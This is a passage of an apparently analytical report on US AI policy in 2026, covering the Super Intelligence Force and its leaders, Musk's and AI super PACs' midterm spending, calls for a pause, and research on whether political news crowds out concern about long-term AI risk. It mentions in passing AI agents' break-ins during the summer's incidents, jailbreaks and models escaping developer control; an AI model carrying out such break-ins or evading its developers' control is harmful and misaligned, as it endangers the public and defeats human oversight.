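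The Force divided its work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads the committee on reporting and response; Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, leads the one on critical infrastructure; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, leads the one on law enforcement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also run a group that will follow up on the accord. A week and a half earlier, nothing the White House had released gave the Force any part in enforcing the accord.

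Michael's committee has the task most directly related to the summer's incidents, which is to work out how AI companies should warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported a stern message to the companies: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The charter raises the possibility of a legal duty to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

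The final report is to cover AI's risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. Two House Democrats criticised the Force in October. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would protect anyone or merely serve as public relations.

The Force asked PCAST for a separate study of three areas of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Congress did not include loss of control in its instructions to Schmidt's commission, but the subject will be hard to leave out of the PCAST study.

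Sacks, who thinks people exaggerate the danger, will lead the study. Several members of the council lead companies whose models or chips the study will cover, and Zuckerberg and Huang have also signed the accord. The study may still be useful, since these people know the technology and PCAST has to hold its full meetings in public. But a finding that the risk is serious would be more credible than a finding that it is small, because the first would go against the interests of the people making it.

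The government also gets advice from the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The article, an Associated Press report, also noted concern about the centre's independence. Closer contact could bring test results to the president's staff faster, but it could also make it harder for the centre, which still has no permanent leader, to publish a result that the White House dislikes.

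### Clayton, Michael and Kupor

Clayton is the second person with the informal title of AI czar, after Sacks, and the first without a career in technology. He studied engineering, then became a Wall Street lawyer and represented Goldman Sachs during the 2008 financial crisis. In Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and he was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The Senate had confirmed him as intelligence director only in July, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), an AFP report.

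His closest colleagues have more industry experience. Michael was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which he had helped build since it opened in 2009, according to Mint. One of Kupor's former partners, Marc Andreessen, sits on PCAST, and the firm supported the ban on state AI laws in 2025. Ferguson is a lawyer who worked for Republican senators.

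All four leaders hold full-time posts that require Senate consent, so they face stricter rules on disclosure and outside pay than Sacks and Musk did. But the main conflict-of-interest law covers an official's present interests, not past loyalties, so it does not stop a former venture capitalist who has sold his stake from working on rules that affect his old firm. Past disputes could also bias officials. The Pentagon, where Michael works, had a bitter dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year over military use of the company's models, and Anthropic would now report its security failures through a system that he designs.

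Clayton also has less time for AI than his title suggests, because he oversees all the American intelligence agencies. If everyday government business crowds out attention to long-term AI risk, it could well do so in a job like his.

His views so far are close to his predecessor's. He told The Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted on American primacy in AI, and that "not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks". He expects the government to work out safeguards in dialogue with companies, as the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with banks. But both agencies can punish firms that ignore them. The SEC also once ran a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks, which it closed in September 2008 after three of the five banks had failed or been sold. Its chairman then concluded that voluntary regulation did not work.

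Trump also said at the end of September that he was considering a different body, a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members. Sacks could stay involved without getting his old job back. In March, Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted a senior adviser to the president as saying that "David will always be his crypto and AI czar". The Force's charter lists Sacks as an external participant, along with Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Huang also still advises Trump while his company decides how seriously to take a promise it made to the president.

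### Whether events or people moved the agenda

The first reason to think that events, rather than an appointment, drove policy attention to AI is that attention rose while the White House had no AI czar. Trump did not want the subject raised, and his most trusted adviser on AI was dismissing fears about it. Yet within a month of Amodei's essay, Trump had held a summit with the industry, signed an accord and set up a task force under a member of his cabinet. An appointment can't easily explain these steps, because it came after them.

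Britain had a different government and different advisers, but its ministers and MPs also turned to severe AI risk that autumn. Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 7 September about the agents' break-ins, five days before Amodei's essay, so the essay cannot have prompted him. The break-ins are the most obvious cause common to both countries.

The timing also gives some support to the view that individuals influenced policy. Trump promised a czar a week after Amodei's essay and less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. He had not done so after the Hugging Face attack in July or after METR published its findings in August. The summer's incidents became harder to dismiss as technical failures in tests once the companies' own leaders described them as warnings. However, Amodei and Musk had issued warnings for years with little effect on this administration, which suggests that the incidents gave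 the September warnings their force.

Electoral politics may have contributed as much as either. AI had become a volatile issue before the November vote, as voters objected to data centres and their effect on electricity bills and worried about losing their jobs. Even a president who thought the dangers of AI were a hoax would have had reason to be seen acting on it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the new attention went to long-term risk. The lunch on 29 September was partly about building more data centres, and the Department of Labor, rather than the Force, is responsible for workforce effects.

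Individuals had more influence over the response than over the timing. The incidents could have led to a licensing agency, a reporting law or the mandatory tests that some Republicans wanted. They led instead to a one-page pledge that a chief executive had proposed, because Trump opposed regulation and the people he listened to offered him an alternative. In Kingdon's terms, events made officials see a problem, and people with access chose the proposal. Zuckerberg could do this as a dinner guest. His unpaid seat on a council that had yet to publish anything on AI does not seem to have mattered.

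Clayton's appointment is a partial test of whether an industry background matters. In his first two months he took up incident reporting and law enforcement, which Sacks had shown little interest in, but he kept the voluntary approach and the argument about staying ahead of China. The incidents would have pushed any czar toward reporting and enforcement, and Trump's instructions would have held any czar to the voluntary approach and the China argument. A recommendation in the February report that Congress require companies to report incidents would be a clearer sign that background matters, since Sacks has opposed most such requirements and Trump has so far ruled out new regulation.

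## Elon Musk's and the AI industry's money in the 2026 midterm elections

Several technology executives spent heavily on the 2026 elections for Congress. Conflict-of-interest law does not cover donors, but federal political committees must name them in filings that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes, so the public can learn more about what Elon Musk gave in 2026 than about what he owned while he led DOGE.

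### Musk's return to political giving

Musk soon returned to Republican politics after his quarrel with Trump in June 2025. He dropped his plan for a new party that summer, and in July 2026 he restarted America PAC, the super PAC he had set up for the 2024 election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of the candidates. According to Hindustan Times' *$445 million and counting*, Musk gave $355 million between July and mid-October, an average of $3.6 million a day.

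Allison and Hull found in *Musk's donations top $445 million in push for Republicans in US midterms*, based on FEC filings, that Musk had donated more than $445 million in the two-year election cycle by mid-October. That was far more than he spent on the 2024 elections, when Trump was on the ballot.

Press reports gave several lower totals, mostly because they covered a shorter period or fewer recipients. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), an Associated Press report of 12 October, put his giving at $276 million, but it counted only money given since July and predated the filings that disclosed his October gifts. Adding the $77 million he gave America PAC in the first two weeks of October makes $353 million, very close to the Hindustan Times figure. The other $90 million or so dates from before July 2026. Politico's total of just over $442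 million, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Pours Another $76 Million to Boost GOP* (2026), differs only slightly. After the election, NBC News put his spending on Republicans' congressional campaigns, a narrower category, at about $250 million, according to Rediff (2026). Even the highest figure is incomplete, because it stops almost three weeks before the vote.

The largest share of the money went to the Senate race in Texas. In September Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, which passed the money to a group supporting Ken Paxton against the Democrat James Talarico. America PAC spent another $33.1 million on the Texas race, as well as $9.4 million on the Senate race in Ohio and $8.6 million on the Senate race in Michigan.

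Musk had business reasons to want Republicans to keep Congress. Allison and Hull point out that regulators will have to examine his planned merger of Tesla and SpaceX, and that a Democratic House could investigate DOGE.

### What Musk told voters

On 30 October, four days before the election, Musk argued on X that people should vote for Republican senators, in a post that ANI's *Game over for America* (2026) reprints in full. He predicted that if Democrats won the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2028, they would make Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. states, legalise everyone living in the country illegally, and enlarge the Supreme Court. He said this would make the United States a permanent one-party state, and called other reasons "irrelevant compared to this one".

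AI was not among Musk's reasons. He had made a similar argument about immigration and one-party rule before the 2024 election, as Commander (2026) recalled in *Elon Musk warns 2028 Democratic sweep could mean "end of democracy"*. But since then he had compared reforming the government to cleaning a beach before a tsunami of AI, and in September 2026 he had backed Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Someone who expected superintelligence within a year or two would have good reason to care more about who regulated AI in 2027 than about who controlled the Senate in 2029.

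A campaign post does not list all of a donor's motives. Musk may have thought a Republican Congress would be better for xAI, and mentioning AI would have been awkward because many voters disliked it and his party's leader opposed regulating it. Still, the post is his clearest statement of which issue should decide the election, and it suggests that AI risk was not guiding his political giving. Musk put everyday politics ahead of long-term risk here, but he held no office then, so government duties were not taking up his time.

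### Leading the Future and Public First

The AI industry had two election funds of its own, with opposing goals. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws, much as David Sacks did. Marc Andreessen, who sits on PCAST, and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million.

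The fund copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supporting friendly candidates in both parties.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections, though the gift could still free other donors' money for campaigning. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture and could cite these gifts as evidence. But at least two of the state laws written by Public First's candidates apply mainly to the largest developers, including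 Anthropic.

The two funds fought hardest over a Manhattan House seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's safety law for the largest AI developers, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The fund also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sledge found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished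 with just over $20 million unspent, and Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Advertisements that did not mention AI

Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two funds had spent more than $50 million through their super PACs in nearly 50 races, and that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI.

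Other totals are higher. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Bloomberg reported that Public First spent more than $63 million, based on the group's own numbers, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Bloomberg's totals may include state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. By any of these counts, Musk alone gave several times as much as both funds spent.

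Leading the Future's position on AI was unpopular, which gave it an obvious reason to avoid the subject in its advertisements. Public First avoided it too, although its position was popular. Both funds probably judged that voters cared more about other things, and that the best way to elect a friendly candidate was to advertise on whatever issues worked in that district. The AI message was meant for legislators, who could see who had paid for the advertisements. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying quiet on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Such spending can change what officials are willing to propose without drawing public attention to AI.

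The AI industry's money does not reliably buy agreement, though. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, later supported state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the fund's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

### Candidates and groups who campaigned on AI

In September neither party wanted to make AI safety a main campaign issue, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*. Yet in a Politico poll, 62% of respondents said they would stop if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders told his colleagues that "candidates have got to start talking about it now", according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*.

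Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC started in June to oppose the AI industry's political funds, ran advertisements against members of both parties over their positions on AI. It spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican. Both lost. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed said AI was the most important issue in the election and called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to regulate AI.

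Even these campaigns were often about more immediate concerns. El-Sayed linked AI to jobs and the cost of living. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who ran for governor of Texas, campaigned on unease about data centres, which many voters associate with higher electricity bills.

### The results

Democrats won both chambers. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, up from 47, and had won 260 of the 435 House seats by 4 December, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. They won 56% of the national House vote to the Republicans' 42%, which NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) calls the biggest margin since the elections after Watergate.

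| Race | Musk's money or AI in the campaign | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Musk's largest commitment, at least $190 million by mid-October | James Talarico (Democrat) |
| Ohio, Senate | America PAC spent $9.4 million for the Republican, Jon Husted; Brown campaigned on data centres | Sherrod Brown (Democrat) |
| Michigan, Senate | America PAC spent $8.6 million for the Republican, Mike Rogers; El-Sayed wanted to ban superintelligence | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
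| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| California's 11th District, House | Scott Wiener wrote state AI safety legislation; Public First supported him | Scott Wiener (Democrat) |
| Colorado's 8th District, House | Manny Rutinel sponsored his state's AI law; Public First supported him | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

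The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Democrats took nine Republican seats and gained nine overall, so they kept all of their own seats, including Michigan's.

Republicans lost all three Senate races where Musk's role was most prominent, despite his spending. That spending totaled about $224 million in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). It is less clear whether his involvement hurt Republicans. Talarico ran an advertisement accusing Musk of trying to buy a senator, and named Musk among his opponents in his victory speech. But Democrats also won in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, so a national swing, rather than Musk, could explain the Texas results.

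The two AI funds' win rates are also poor evidence of influence. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 17, but Leading the Future had put much of its money into safe seats. Wiener won a San Francisco district where a Democrat was almost certain to win. He wrote SB 1047, the California safety bill that Musk supported in 2024, and the milder law that the state passed a year later. Rutinel's win is better evidence of whether a record of regulating AI hurts a candidate, because Colorado's 8th District is closely divided. Both men will bring detailed knowledge of AI law to Congress without having worked for an AI company.

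### AI as a reason for voting

In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. Voters still put the economy first, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The question combined AI with data centres, so the answers do not show how many people were thinking about loss of control. In a separate NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but that harm could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. Opposition to data centres was strongest in local ballots, where voters rejected them in 40 of 41 measures. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes that opposition to electricity prices, noise and other effects of the sites, as well as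 to AI itself.

An exit poll also cannot show that an issue changed anyone's vote. Most Republicans told CBS that they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they mostly voted Republican. Anger over the cost of living and the war with Iran gave Democrats a large advantage, and they would probably have won the House without the AI issue.

### Calls for a pause in the new majority

The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that "a pause on advanced AI development" and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda on its first day in control. She was an original supporter of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Sanders had introduced in September.

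The House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would stop companies from training or modifying any system that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a level that the leading models of 2023 had probably reached. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would also ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations. It will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

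The calls grew louder in late November, after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes four senators who demanded action. Sanders wanted an immediate pause. Mark Kelly asked for independent examiners inside the companies, similar to what Amodei had proposed. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year.

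A pause is still a minority position among Democrats. Representative Ted Lieu promised hearings and "reasonable" safeguards, according to Gândul's *Democrații iau în considerare să limiteze dezvoltarea accelerată a superinteligenței*, a Romanian report. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus by early December on what a bill should include, or on whether federal rules should override state laws. The leading proposals were safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, and mandatory incident reporting. A new group, Irreplaceable, was spending at least $1 million on a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

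Musk replied to Ansari's post with "It's a Brave New World", which could be read as mockery or resignation. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, gave a more practical answer. He said AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate and told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are willing to slow some of their work, but that falls well short of accepting a legal ban on training.

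Hunt is right about the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and Democrats will have 56. Trump can also veto bills, and an override would take two-thirds of both chambers, about 30 more House votes than Democrats have. But Democrats will control the committees from January and can hold hearings without Republicans or the president. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

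## Evidence on whether everyday politics displaces long-term AI risk

When Democrats take over the congressional committees in January 2027, they will have plenty to pursue besides AI, including the cost of living, the war with Iran and DOGE. Some people who worry about long-term AI risk expect subjects like these to crowd it out. Politics could do this by taking up leaders' time, filling the government's agenda or drawing away the public's concern. There is very little evidence on leaders' time, some indirect evidence on governments, and a fair amount on the public, though much of the evidence on the public comes from research on climate change.

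### A leader's time

Politicians are short of time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes members of Congress as dividing limited hours among hundreds of policy areas, campaigning and constituents. This is a premise rather than a measurement, and it does not show that they neglect AI risk. Busy officials drop whatever matters least to them or can wait, which may not be AI risk.

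Diaries would help settle the question, and economists have used them to study how chief executives work. But Musk and Sacks have not published theirs, and the White House did not disclose even how many days Sacks worked.

Musk is the best available test because he is the only person in these cases whose government job had little to do with AI. If long hours at DOGE had stopped him campaigning for AI rules, he should have resumed soon after he left, but he did not publicly support slowing AI development until September 2026. His case cannot settle the question for other leaders, and he still had other demands on his time after DOGE because he returned to running several companies.

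### What governments stop talking about

Political scientists have measured crowding out in governments more carefully. In *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) studied the annual speeches in which governments announce their priorities, such as the US State of the Union address. They sorted about 50,000 policy statements from the United States, Britain, France, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands into 19 topics. The statements mostly date from the 1940s or 1950s to the mid-2000s.

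They then calculated how evenly each speech spread its attention, using a measure called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the speech about topic i. A speech on a single topic scores 0, and a speech divided equally among all 19 topics scores 2.94. In the researchers' example, a speech that gives 50% to one topic, 25% to another and 5% to each of five others scores 1.44. If the largest topic takes over the shares of the five small ones, the score falls to 0.56. If the two largest topics swap shares, the score does not change.

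When governments talked more about the economy, defence, international affairs or the running of government, their speeches covered a narrower range of subjects. International affairs had the largest effect. A speech that gave half its space to it scored about 0.52 lower on range, a large drop given that American speeches averaged 2.12. Jennings and colleagues concluded that these core subjects crowd out optional ones but not each other. Which party was in power made little difference, and allowing for election years did not change the conclusions.

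In this scheme, a budget fight would count as economics, the war with Iran as defence or international affairs, and DOGE as the running of government. Most AI policy would fall under science, technology and communications. Of the 19 topics, that one was most strongly associated with wide-ranging speeches, so governments tended to mention technology when they were also talking about many other things. If this still holds, a war or a recession would tend to push AI out of these speeches.

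Some of this pattern, however, comes from how entropy is calculated. When a topic grows and all the others shrink in proportion, entropy rises if the topic was small and falls if it was large. For a speech of average variety, the threshold is about 10% of the speech. Core subjects already fill much of most speeches, while technology rarely does. Jennings and colleagues say that size alone does not explain their result, but the coefficients don't show that wars push out technology in particular. The result for defence also disappears without the American speeches. The American data end in 2005, long before AI was a regular subject of government.

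A speech is also a poor guide to what the rest of the government is doing. In Britain, for example, the AI Security Institute's budget kept growing after ministers turned their attention to economic growth. Bevan and Jennings (2012), in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared American and British speeches, laws and budgets from 1951 to 2003 with what the public called the most important problem. Speeches matched the public's priorities most closely, and the match was weaker for decisions that are harder to make.

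If core subjects do not crowd each other out, AI may keep more policy attention during a war as a defence subject than as a science subject. This may be one reason why people who want attention for AI keep presenting it as a national security issue, as Schmidt's commission did and as Britain did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. However, security officials tend to concentrate on hackers and foreign governments, and may have less interest in a model that escapes its developer's control.

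Everyday politics can also help AI proposals. Congress passed many of Schmidt's recommendations in an annual defence bill, because a bill that has to pass attracts proposals that could not pass alone. Budget disputes can have the same effect. In January 2026, during negotiations that failed to prevent a partial government shutdown, lawmakers largely rejected the deep cuts to science and technology funding that the Trump administration wanted, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

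Specialists in Congress also kept working on AI during the 2026 campaign. In June, five months before the election, the House Science Committee amended a bill on the Commerce Department's testing centre by voice vote, adding standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their outputs, and a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. That last subject bears closely on long-term AI risk, because systems that improve their successors could advance faster than people can check them. But Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew a proposal to raise the centre's authorised funding to $100 million.

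### Counts of AI in legislatures

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contain the fullest counts of official attention to AI.

| What Stanford counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 | 102 in 2025 |
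| US federal regulations related to AI | 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024 | 58 in 2025 |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 in 2020 | 150 in 2025 |

Newer bill counts show the same interest and very few federal results. Members of Congress introduced 145 AI bills between January 2025 and February 2026 and passed one, according to *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* by Legis1, a company that sells legislative tracking. State legislators had filed more than 150 AI bills in 19 states by 13 January 2026, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026).

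These numbers make it hard to argue that everyday politics has pushed AI as a whole off the agenda, but they are much less informative about long-term risk. Stanford sorts the witnesses into 12 subject areas, none of which is loss of control or catastrophic risk. The largest are general AI governance, with 113 witnesses between 2017 and 2025, and national security and defence, with 74.

The count of regulations also mixes rules that restrict AI with orders that remove restrictions. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, issued 28 of the 58 regulations, among them Trump's order to remove barriers to AI and his order against state AI laws. The White House therefore scored as highly attentive to AI, which is accurate in a sense, although it was dismantling its predecessor's safety policy.

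Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings also rose, from 13% in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025. The share of academics fell from 26% to 15%, and that of government officials from 35% to 10%. This could affect which dangers legislators hear about, since company witnesses have reasons to discuss competition with China and fewer reasons to discuss pausing AI development. But the private sector now builds most of the leading models, so committees would have called more of its people anyway.

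Keyword counts can go wrong in simpler ways. *Hearings*, an unofficial online list, includes any congressional meeting with AI in its title or in the name of the committee holding it. Its May 2026 entries include a hearing on "court packing" (enlarging the Supreme Court), apparently because the subcommittee's name includes artificial intelligence. Trump's September 2026 order to rename artificial intelligence in federal documents will cause the opposite error, because searches for the old term will show a fall in attention that did not happen.

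### A worked example with monthly counts

Congress often holds hearings in response to events. In the congressional data compiled for *C-QUERI* (2025), the House committee that oversees banks held clearly more hearings after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. This makes it harder to measure an adviser's effect by comparing the months before and after their arrival, because an event in the same period could also change the number of hearings.

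Suppose a technology executive becomes a government's AI adviser in the same month that a company releases an alarming new model. A second country gets the same news about the model but appoints no such adviser.

| | AI hearings in each of the six months before | Average | AI hearings in each of the six months after | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the adviser | 10, 9, 11, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 22, 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 17 | +7 |
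| Country without one | 8, 7, 9, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 19, 17, 15, 13, 11, 9 | 14 | +6 |

Hearings rose by seven a month in the first country, which had an adviser, and by six a month in the country without one, so the news probably explains most of the increase. The remaining difference of one hearing a month is about as large as the variation before the adviser arrived.

Even this comparison assumes that the news would have had the same effect in both countries. If the company were based in the first country, legislators there might have reacted more strongly. If the news alone would have added eight hearings a month, the adviser reduced attention by one hearing a month. Whether the adviser increased or reduced attention therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly.

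The adviser's departure is just as easy to misread. Interest in the new model fades over the six months, and hearings fall from 22 to 12. If the adviser then leaves and the count settles at ten, the average will have fallen from 17 to ten, and people will say the government lost interest in AI when the adviser left. An election can mislead in the same way, because legislators hold fewer hearings on everything while they campaign.

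In the real cases, it is hard to isolate a leader's effect on attention to AI risk. Hogarth joined the British government less than three weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Sacks left shortly before the White House became alarmed about the Mythos model, so a simple comparison would suggest that his absence raised attention to AI risk. Stanford publishes its American counts by year, and Musk's whole time in office fell within one year, so the counts can't separate his time in office from the rest of that year.

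*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the claim that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then increased worry about extinction.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories of AI catastrophe make people care less about harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

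Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI catastrophe. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

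The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing.

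One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after the correction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

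Hoes and Gilardi tested the reverse claim, that concern about long-term AI risk displaces concern about present harms. Their results still bear on whether everyday politics displaces long-term risk, because one version of that idea assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide. If they did, the increase in worry about catastrophe would probably have reduced worry about present harms. It did not, which makes a fixed amount of worry less plausible in general.

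Nobody in the experiments read about prices, wars or elections. The experiments covered two kinds of harm, both from AI, so reading about one could easily remind people of the other, which a story about petrol prices would not do. Participants could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas a government has to choose what to work on. They answered soon after reading five headlines, but an election campaign lasts for months. A direct test would show some people ordinary political news and others nothing, then ask both groups about losing control of AI.

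The result also concerns individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts it as evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument but notes that it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes similarly told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, treats the study as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true", but three experiments with headlines cannot establish that.

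Low public concern about extinction may have little to do with politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot picture themselves in extinction scenarios. Those obstacles would remain even without political news. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, but also a reason to test them honestly.

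### Finite worry and finite attention

Research on climate change is more relevant because it examines whether an urgent problem reduces concern about a slow one. Much of it tests the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, that people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. Covid-19 provided a natural experiment because it caused a large new worry suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the climate.

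Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023) that as people paid more attention to Covid-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. In an early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), they found the same for terrorism. They concluded that people may have a limited supply of attention to threats, but that there was little evidence of a limited supply of worry.

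In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, before the pandemic and a few months into it. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19. Because the same people answered both times, a change in who answered cannot explain the result.

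Other studies, however, support the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, that concern about one problem reduces concern about others. *The finite pool of worry* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the abstract of a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021. As Covid-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets about climate change became less negative and contained less fear and anger, which the researchers took as support for the hypothesis. But the tone of tweets is an indirect measure of worry, and the mix of people tweeting about the climate may have changed during the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

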